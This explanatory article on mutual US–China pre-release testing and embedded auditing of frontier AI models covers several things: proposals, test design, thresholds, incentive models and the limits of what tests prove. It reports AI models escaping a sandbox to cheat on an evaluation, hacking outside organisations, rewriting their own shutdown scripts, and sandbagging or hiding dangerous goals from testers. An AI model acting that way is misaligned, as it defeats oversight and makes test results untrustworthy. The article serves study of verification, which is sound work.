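# Mutual pre-release testing and embedded auditors as instruments of international AI oversight

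## What are mutual pre-release testing and embedded auditors?

Mutual pre-release testing and embedded auditing are two proposed ways for rival states, above all the United States and China, to check each other's frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that build these models are called frontier labs. As of December 2026, neither arrangement is in force between rival states. So far there are only proposals, some research on how states could police an AI agreement, and a few trials among companies and governments that already cooperate.

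In pre-release testing (many sources write "pre-deployment testing"), people from outside the developer give a model a set of tasks before the public can use it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon, and dangerous behavior, such as deliberate deception. The testing is mutual when each side tests the other's models on matching terms. An embedded auditor has ongoing, employee-like access to a lab and can follow its work over months, but answers to a body outside the company.

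Testers study one finished model and learn how it responds to the inputs they choose. They learn little about how the company made it, who has already used it, or what other models are on the same servers. An embedded auditor watches the organisation and might notice an undeclared training run or a safety warning that managers overruled. But someone, either the auditor or the lab's staff, still has to test the model to find out what it can do.

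### From training run to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network a vast body of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of the material, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year were trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

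Pretraining produces a model that continues a text fluently but follows instructions badly. Further training, called post-training, makes it useful. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a human or automatic grader rewards the better attempts. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly at this stage. Because the weights keep changing during training, the developer usually has several saved versions of the same model, and the earlier ones may not refuse such requests.

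The next step is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff use the model, often before any customer has seen it, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The last step is release. The developer may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it may publish the weights. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, and nobody can undo the release.

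| Stage | What a mutual tester could observe | What an embedded auditor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nothing directly | The size and purpose of training runs, the chips in use |
| Further training | Only its effects on the finished model | Changes from one version to the next, the lab's own test results |
| Internal deployment | Nothing, unless the agreement requires a test before staff use | Who uses the model, for what, and under which safeguards |
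| Release | The behaviour of the version that the developer hands over | The decision to release, and whether the released version matches the tested one |

The table shows the most that each arrangement could offer. An actual agreement might grant much less.

Two events in 2026, both recounted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, show what a test tied to release can miss. Anthropic at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. A rule requiring outside testing before public release would not have applied while Anthropic held the model back, even though the company could use it. Then in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, in order to cheat on an internal evaluation, had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and reached the systems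 of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An auditor with access to a developer's own experiments might see such an incident, but a rival testing the finished model shortly before launch would not.

### Why a state would want to check before holding back

A government that limits its own labs slows their progress immediately, but the benefit depends on what the other government does. Verification is any process that gives one party better grounds to believe that another is keeping an agreed rule. Wasil and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that nations can detect non-compliance even when the violator is trying to hide it. Drawing on earlier work on war and arms control, they argue that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

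Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint (keeping to an agreed limit on frontier AI) and racing. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters to the argument.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
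| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. The worst outcome for each is to be the only one restrained, because the other would then gain a lead in a technology with military uses. Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

Which of these outcomes the two sides reach depends on what each believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that sees, for example, a 60 per cent chance of its rival showing restraint will still race, even though it would prefer that both stop.

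If inspections catch half of all Chinese breaches early enough for the United States to resume racing and recover the payoff of 2, being cheated is worth 1 on average instead of 0. The value of restraint becomes 3*p* + 1, and the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. The government at 60 per cent now chooses restraint because it loses less if it is wrong about its rival, even though it trusts that rival no more than before. A record of clean inspections could also raise *p*, provided the inspections were good enough to have found a breach.

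The example assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to racing alone. If a lone lead were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would yield more whatever the other side did. Reassurance would not help, and detection would have to make cheating unprofitable. If the other side had a probability *d* of learning of each breach in time to resume racing, the cheater could expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint once *d* exceeds one third. In both cases, a breach discovered after the violator has secured its lead leaves the victim with 0. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning signs that are reliable and that appear early, before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

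Both instruments need a rule to verify, and that rule largely determines which instrument is useful. Testing suits a rule about what a model may do, such as a ban on releasing models that give working instructions for a nerve agent, but is poorly suited to a rule about how much computing a lab may use. Wasil and colleagues set out to detect two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and none of their ten methods tests a finished model. The closest to embedded auditing is what they call AI developer inspections, which include interviews with staff, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. The other nine range from satellite images and customs data to chips that report their own location.

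### Where the proposals come from

The best-known proposal for mutual testing comes from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and, through it, the AI developer xAI. He has set it out at least twice, and the versions differ in ways that matter for a state.

Musk proposed the July 2026 version in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. The leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each would give its competitors a week or two of early access to review a new model. Under such a system, Musk said, "competitors can keep each other honest." As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported it, he argued that an official who lacks deep technical knowledge and is not working at the frontier will struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. Musk wanted the system to start immediately and thought even six months was a long delay. According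 to the summary published with the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a regulator that combines public and private bodies.

Accounts differ on what role governments would play. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk called for government action only where a company has flagged a problem and is not working to fix it. In IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Chinese developers would take part alongside American ones, and the labs would report potential risks to the authorities in both Washington and Beijing. A Chinese rendering of the interview, 财经会议圈's *马斯克：AI浪潮无法阻挡，中国终将领跑* (2026), combines the two accounts, with reviewers going to the American and Chinese regulators if the developer refuses to make changes. In that version, governments would be involved only as a last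 step, and each would learn about faults in the other country's models.

Musk returned to the idea by video link at the All-In Summit, a technology podcast's conference in Los Angeles from September 13 to 15, 2026. The fullest account is *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), published by the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网. Musk said that every AI company has a test harness, a collection of tests for whether a model will help to make biological or nuclear weapons or will deliberately deceive. He proposed that each company run its model through every other company's harness as well as its own, with developers giving their peers API access before release. If a developer left a reported problem unresolved, its competitors could declare publicly that the release was unsafe, and Musk expected the resulting threat of legal liability to constrain developers in practice. The scheme would need no new law and could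 begin at once.

The proposed participants were xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's leading AI companies, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). Musk said there would be three or four Chinese companies and that the scheme could not really work without them. He described it as companies having competitors mark their homework instead of marking it themselves. The rival labs had not agreed to the scheme when news outlets reported it.

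An uncooperative developer would face regulators under the July version, and bad publicity and the courts under the September version. A rival's public warning could be expensive for an American company preparing to sell shares. Musk did not explain how the same warning would restrain a Chinese developer whose government wanted the model released, and the threat of legal liability in the United States seems weak there. A competitor has the skill to find a fault and good reason to look for one, but it has equally good reason to exaggerate a fault that would delay a rival product. The published accounts of the plan include no referee or test score that would settle a dispute.

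Embedded auditing has a separate origin. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier capabilities and for outside evaluation, including evaluators embedded in the labs. Musk publicly agreed with Amodei but then clarified, 澎湃新闻 reported, that he agreed about the seriousness of the risk, not with the whole plan for slowing down and regulating. Another 2026 proposal, whole-lab inspection, would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access and read-only digital access to each other's labs. Since 2024, the research literature has expanded beyond catalogues of methods like that of Wasil and colleagues. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims and sorts the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and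 infrastructure-based methods.

### Company, government and rival state

Discussions of AI testing often conflate three arrangements: companies testing each other, a government testing companies under its own law, and a state testing a rival state's companies. The technical work may look the same in each, but the arrangements differ in who receives the result and who can act on it.

Companies have already tested one another's models, though not before release. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models through an API, with some external safeguards relaxed. The models were already public, as 东方财富网 notes. Several large developers also exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta,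 Microsoft and OpenAI. They do not share unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Musk's own xAI is not a member. Musk's plan would therefore go well beyond what even American companies do now.

Governments have begun to look at their own companies' models before release. Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government oversee unreleased models. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the commentator Dave Kasten, who called the order's 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was how much the government would get to see inside the companies. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, OpenAI previewed its plans and the models'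 capabilities for the US government. It described this as a short-term step and did not expect it to become standard.

None of this gives a rival state much assurance. If CAISI finds an American model safe, Beijing has only the American government's word for it, and Washington would be in the same position with a Chinese review. A distrustful government needs its own people to run the tests, or a method whose outcome does not depend on trusting the other side's people. Either one requires the consent of the state where the lab is located. The lab cannot give that consent itself, and a domestic regulator has no power to demand it from another state.

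Musk's plan involves more than one of these relations. The testers would be companies, but some American and Chinese companies would test each other's models, and at the summit Musk suggested that the United States might reach an agreement with China to set up the peer review. A Chinese developer with early access to an American model would be a commercial competitor, and Washington would also have to consider what that developer might pass on to Beijing. Beijing would have the same concern about giving xAI or Google access to Chinese models. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a sweeping AI deal was unlikely at Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the week after Musk spoke.

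## How would states test each other's models before release?

No mutual testing agreement is in force, so anyone designing a scheme has to draw on published proposals and the rules each government already applies to its own companies. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies pre-release testing as the strongest point of agreement. The details are harder to agree on because most of them favour one side.

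### Which models, and how much notice?

The two governments could use training compute, capability or release to decide which models to test. A compute threshold would cover any model trained with more than an agreed number of FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training in this way. A lab knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, so it could give notice months before there is a model to test. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Sheehan observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. A threshold based on American training runs could therefore miss an equally capable Chinese model.

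A capability threshold addresses the danger directly. IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, endorsed this approach in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which says that models below an early-warning threshold need only limited testing and models above it need much stronger assurance. But someone must test a model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold. Under the June 2026 US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. China could hardly accept a threshold it isn't allowed to read, so a joint scheme would need a shared one.

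The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a relative threshold on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. Separate comparisons are sensible because a model that trails overall may still lead in one dangerous field. But a relative threshold loosens whenever anyone publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, because every slightly weaker model then qualifies for the standard procedure.

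The simplest is a release threshold, under which each lab on an agreed list submits every new model before customers can use it. States could also combine the three thresholds. A lab would have to give notice of a large training run, a short screening test would identify the models that need a full one, and no listed lab could release a model without the screening.

The notice might state the planned release date, the approximate training compute, and whether the lab intends to publish the weights. Shortly before the Trump–Xi talks in September 2026, the United States and China proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). This is the nearest thing to an official channel for such notices, but the two governments would have to widen its purpose to cover planned releases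 as well as incidents. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Such a group could receive the notices and appoint the testers.

### What would the testers do, and where?

Most proposals name the same three dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), for example, would have auditors review models for all three. In a cyber test, testers ask the model to break into a simulated computer network. In a biology test, specialists judge whether the model's advice would help a person with little training to obtain, grow or spread a pathogen. In a test for loss of control, testers give the model a chance to copy itself,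 evade monitoring or resist being switched off, and record what it does.

Some of these tests could harm the side that permits them. A successful cyber test on real software produces a working attack, which the testing government could keep. A good biology test reveals which steps the testing country's experts consider hardest. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. Testers could reduce the problem by using software written for the purpose and harmless stand-ins for pathogens, but this would make the tests less realistic.

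Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the skill to evaluate models and the power to regulate them often belong to different people. A joint scheme could pair each side's technical institute with an official who can make commitments for its government. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* favours a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept. No such agency exists, and it would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom work for the labs it would judge.

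The location of the tests determines how much each side gives away. If testers send questions from their own offices to the developer's servers, the weights stay with the developer, but the testers cannot easily confirm which model they are testing. If they run the model on their own machines, they need a copy of the weights. A site in a third country, or hardware that shields the model from both parties, might be a compromise.

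The test site must also contain the model. After the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had hacked outside organisations three times, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If an American model escaped while Chinese officials were testing it and attacked an American company, Washington might well mistake the attack for a Chinese operation. US agencies led by the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since issued voluntary guidance on securing test environments, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. A joint testing scheme could use that guidance as a starting point.

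The length of the test is a compromise between thoroughness and commercial cost. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft of the American order allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry pushed for 14, and the signed order settled on 30. The 30 days run up to the model's release to selected "trusted partners", which comes before release to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as a possible weakness of the order that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks.

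The results would have to go to both governments and the developer, but probably not in full. A complete account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would be a target for attackers. The two sides could exchange scores and a short explanation, and let a few named people examine the full record at the test site.

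### How much access would testers need?

| Access | What testers can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could get from the finished product | A rival could train its own model on the answers |
| A version without refusals | What the model is able to do, whether or not it would normally agree | Dangerous answers reach a rival government |
| Visible reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and sometimes whether it suspected a test | The written steps are especially useful for imitating the model |
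| Ability to retrain | What a thief or a downloader could turn the model into | A rival learns how to adapt the model to its own ends |
| The weights | All of the above, plus the network's internal workings | Permanent loss of the model |

If a tester uses ordinary queries to ask for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to share it. Guardrails also change a model's behaviour. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

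The right level depends on how the developer will release the model. If customers will use it only through a company's servers, testing a version without refusals shows how much harm the company's safeguards prevent. If the developer will publish the weights, testers also need to retrain the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same, and modest retraining can remove its refusals.

Even the lowest level of access is sensitive between rivals, because testers could use it for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security considers the accusation technically weak. Whether or not it is true, the accusation suggests that Washington would be wary of letting Chinese testers put privileged questions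 to a US model for a month. Limiting and logging queries would make distillation harder, but the limit would also give testers fewer attempts to draw out the model's full ability.

### What should follow a bad result?

The mildest consequence of a failed test is a report to both governments, which leaves the decision with the developer and its own regulator. A tester gains little by exaggerating, since the report can't block the release. It may even gain by keeping quiet about a flaw, because a flaw in a rival's widely used model is valuable to an intelligence service. The developer has fairly good reason to cooperate, because it receives free expert criticism and risks only embarrassment or pressure at home.

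An agreed delay would give the developer time to repair the fault and submit the model again. It would also give the tester's country a reason to raise false alarms. Suppose that country gains 1 unit from each day of delay and loses 20 units, through lost credibility and retaliation, if referees expose a false alarm. If referees expose half of all false alarms, the expected loss from raising one is 10 units, so the country gains overall whenever the delay exceeds ten days. In general, if *g* is the daily gain, *c* the penalty and *q* the chance of exposure, the longest delay that gives no reason to lie is *qc*/*g*. The daily gain is probably largest when the race is closest, so the safe limit on delays would be shortest then.

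A veto would make these incentives much stronger. The tester could block a competitor's product, and the developer would respond by submitting a weaker model or keeping its best one for internal use, where the veto would not apply. Fear of retaliation would restrain both sides, but only while each had a release of similar value coming up. The American order does not authorise even the US government to require approval of new models, so a Chinese veto over American releases looks unlikely.

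Washington has nonetheless come close to exercising a veto at home. Forlini reports that in June 2026 it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. MacCarthy calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Just Security proposes that each government admit foreign models to its own market only if they pass testing, which would give the tests some force without a veto over releases abroad. Neither government would need the other's consent. But failing a foreign model would then protect domestic companies from competition, so the tester would again have an incentive to obstruct.

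American commentators disagree about whether to seek binding consequences. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements to place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. Brookings objects that this would turn a dialogue on reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. A report to both governments therefore seems the most likely starting point, though it is also the option least able to stop a dangerous release.

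### A hypothetical 30 days

This example and its numbers are invented. Lab A, in the United States, plans to sell access to a closed model. Lab C, in China, plans to publish its model's weights. Their governments have agreed to exchange test results, and a failed test delays release by up to ten days. A model fails the biology test if it scores at least 10 percentage points above the best model that anyone can already download.

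On day 1, each lab gives the other side's testers a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. It also opens a connection to isolated servers. The teams spend days 2 to 4 checking the connection and running practice questions.

From day 5 to day 12, they compare the ordinary product with a version that does not refuse. Without refusals, Lab A's model takes control of a simulated power station in 6 of 20 attempts. With the normal safeguards on, it never succeeds. The Chinese team records both results.

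From day 13 to day 20, the American team retrains Lab C's model on a few hundred harmless biology examples, after which it no longer refuses. It then answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, compared with 55 for the best downloadable model. The model fails because the gap is 15 points.

The teams exchange draft findings on day 21, and the labs have until day 24 to reply. Lab A points out that no customer will have the version without refusals. Lab C complains that some of the questions were badly written and asks for another test. From day 25 to day 28, a mixed team puts 50 new questions to Lab C's model and the comparison model. Lab C's model answers 32 correctly (64 per cent) and the comparison model answers 28 (56 per cent). The gap has shrunk to 8 points, which is a pass.

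On day 29 the testers disagree about how to treat a repeated test, which they had not settled beforehand. The Chinese team says the second test replaces the first. The American team wants to combine them, which gives 102 correct answers out of 150 against 83. That gap of almost 13 percentage points is a fail. Both teams accept the raw scores and the threshold. They also have a different problem with the cyber result, because they never agreed whether the pass mark applied to the model or to the protected product. On day 30 both governments receive the agreed figures and a separate set of conclusions from each team.

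The governments need a rule for whether a model can be released if they still disagree about the test results after 30 days. If the release can go ahead, a developer gains by disputing every finding, but if it must wait, a rival gains by refusing to agree. The governments could send the dispute to testers from a third country, with a deadline, but they would still have to decide whether to allow the release in the meantime. One option is to allow hosted services, since a company can withdraw them, and hold back the weights until the dispute is over.

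Under that rule, Lab A could begin selling access while its safeguards were still under review, and Lab C could offer its model online but not for download. If testing led only to a report, both labs could proceed immediately, and nobody could recall Lab C's weights if the American team turned out to be right. If each government could veto the other country's models, the two might trade approvals for reasons unrelated to safety.

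### Open weights and months of internal use

The case of Lab C reflects a real difference between the two countries. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Some American companies, such as Nvidia and Google, also release open-weight models, but the pattern is strong enough that the same terms would affect the two countries differently.

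The developer of a closed model can still fix problems after release by adding a filter, suspending an account or shutting down the service. But a Chinese tester loses its special access when the 30 days end and must then rely on whatever a customer can see. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, but American testers can download one and examine it for as long as they like. Just Security notes that US government testers have already made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. They needed no agreement with Beijing to do so.

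China would thus gain information from mutual testing that it could not get otherwise, while the United States would mostly get information earlier. The benefit to Washington of learning earlier is the chance to stop an irreversible release, but that requires a stronger consequence than a report. Beijing could provide one by stopping a Chinese company from releasing its model's weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the Chinese government has this power, and infers that it has not considered the risks of recent models unacceptable.

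Separating a model's online launch from the release of its weights would help. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27, so it had eleven days in which it could still have withheld them. DeepSeek's new policy formally requires a separate approval for each step. Before publishing any weights, the company will remove external guardrails and test the model again. If the model matches the leading closed ones in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis documents a safety margin. However, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. A joint scheme could add foreign testers at the second approval.

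The other asymmetry is between the models a lab releases and the models it uses internally. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, lets its staff use it to build the next one, and submits it for testing in June. By then the model may have done most of its strategically important work, and a failed test would come five months too late. This weakness affects both countries, but it matters most for whichever country has more capable models in private use.

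The American framework for carrying out the June order deals with only a small part of the problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it would limit employees' access during the 30-day review and require detailed logs of who uses the model. But officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing such a version gives a more accurate picture of what the public will use, but makes the test less useful as an early warning. To close the gap, a joint scheme would have to require testing before staff begin to use a model, and a rival could not check compliance with that rule from outside the lab.

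### What could the domestic schemes contribute?

The United States has skilled testers but little power to compel testing. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that it tests how users might bypass safeguards. CAISI can also work in classified environments, which suits a domestic review but would seriously hinder one shared with other states.

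Companies take part voluntarily, both in these agreements and in the framework under the June order. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the White House finished the framework in August and the companies at its meeting agreed to it, but the White House has not published the text. The framework covers only closed models, according to Axios. A joint scheme with the same limit would leave out most of the leading Chinese models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA director's double role in helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it.

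Two changes in the autumn of 2026 affect the American side. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Its voluntary commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), so it gives foreign governments no right to test anything. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which would give Chinese officials more reason to treat its findings as political.

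China has the power to compel testing, but has used it mainly for other purposes. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China manages the filings, and the rules apply to both foreign and Chinese developers. Just Security describes the assessment as a test of strict content controls. Sheehan writes that later rules cover labels on AI-generated material, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. None of these rules require testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and rules about public services do not cover a lab's internal use of its models.

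There are signs of movement towards such tests. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, although the concerns it addresses include data leaks and factual errors. In July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. So far that has not happened. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights two weeks later, and DeepSeek reaffirmed its open-weight policy in December. Chinese companies also disclose little about their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading developers and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which were available by the launch date, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).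 The companies may have run other tests privately.

A joint scheme could combine American methods for testing dangerous abilities with China's practice of mandatory registration before launch, but each government would first have to change its own rules. The United States would need a way to make companies submit models, and a set of tests it was willing to declassify. China would need to extend its reviews, which focus on the content of online services, to cover weapons, loss of control and models with published weights. Sheehan's more modest alternative, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", would require none of these changes. Each country would keep testing its own models and share some of its methods with the other. Each would still have to trust the other's results, but their testers would at least learn whether they were looking for the same dangers.

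## What would a test result prove to the other side?

When a team of testers tells its government that a foreign model passed, it is reporting that a certain system gave acceptable answers to certain inputs on certain days. The government wants to know something else: whether the model now in use is dangerous. To get from the report to that conclusion, it must also accept five claims:

1. The testers had the same model that the developer released.
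2. They drew out the most the model can do.
3. The model behaved during the test as it does in ordinary use.
4. The test covered the dangers that matter.
5. Nothing about the model or the system around it has changed since.

Developers already argue for the safety of their models in this way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a series of claims about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One was that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. That finding gives little assurance without the next claim, that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

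Small doubts about each claim add up. If a government gives each of the five a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

The verification value of a test is how far its result should change a sceptical government's belief that the other side is keeping the rule. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a Chinese model is below an agreed danger limit, and that models below the limit pass the test 95 per cent of the time. If only 20 per cent of models above the limit pass, a pass should raise Washington's confidence to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or 88 per cent. If the developer can disguise its models so that 80 per cent of the dangerous ones pass, a pass should raise it only to 64 per cent. These invented numbers show why a test that is useful between friendly governments may be nearly worthless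 between rivals.

### Is it the same model, and does it stay the same?

A model's identity is usually fixed with a cryptographic hash, the "digital fingerprint" in the 30-day example. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code, or to work back from the code to the weights. A developer can therefore give a rival the code before the test without revealing the weights. If it later releases different weights, their code will not match the one the rival holds.

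This works well for open-weight models, because the testers can download the released file and calculate the code themselves. Nobody outside the company sees a closed model's file, so the developer could report the correct code while its servers ran another model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest hardware that calculates and signs the code itself, though they are unsure that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also suggest repeating some of the tests on the public service after release. That might expose a crude substitution, but a model's answers vary between attempts, so a small difference in scores would prove little.

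Even a perfect match covers only the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Both would have the same weight hash. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic updated it to reflect a change in how another of Fable 5's safeguards behaved, and that change would not have altered the hash either.

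Developers can also change a model's scaffolding, the software that lets it plan, keep notes and use tools over many steps. Scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing what AI systems can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If a tested model got better scaffolding or a new tool after release, it might be able to do much more with the same weights.

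Further training creates a different difficulty because it alters the weights, so the old code no longer matches and the earlier test result doesn't apply to the new weights. The mismatch doesn't show whether the developer made a trivial correction or trained the model in virology, since either would change the code completely. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it to the public. They propose tamper-resistant records that could show that one model is derived from another with only a few changes. This would help, but a small change to the weights can greatly affect behaviour, for example by removing a model's refusals.

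In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. In a mutual testing scheme, the conditions would have to specify the system's weights, scaffolding, tools and safeguards. The two governments would then have to decide which changes require a new test, since no developer would accept a 30-day review of every update.

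### Did the testers see everything the model can do?

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers may lack the time, the access or the right idea, and the difference between what they achieve and what someone else could achieve is called the elicitation gap. Users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a capability test always gives a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one.

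Developers have this problem even with full access to their own models. Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions rarely enough to escape notice in testing. It concluded that the test had "clearly under-elicited" the model, which undermined its confidence in the result, and it had no other test to use.

The gap can also be deliberate. Sandbagging is intentional underperformance in a test, by either a model or its developer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of whether testers can detect it. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a game in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. The red team trained some to score lower in certain tests than they could, and gave others harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A blue team of the same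 size then tried to work out which models were sandbagging.

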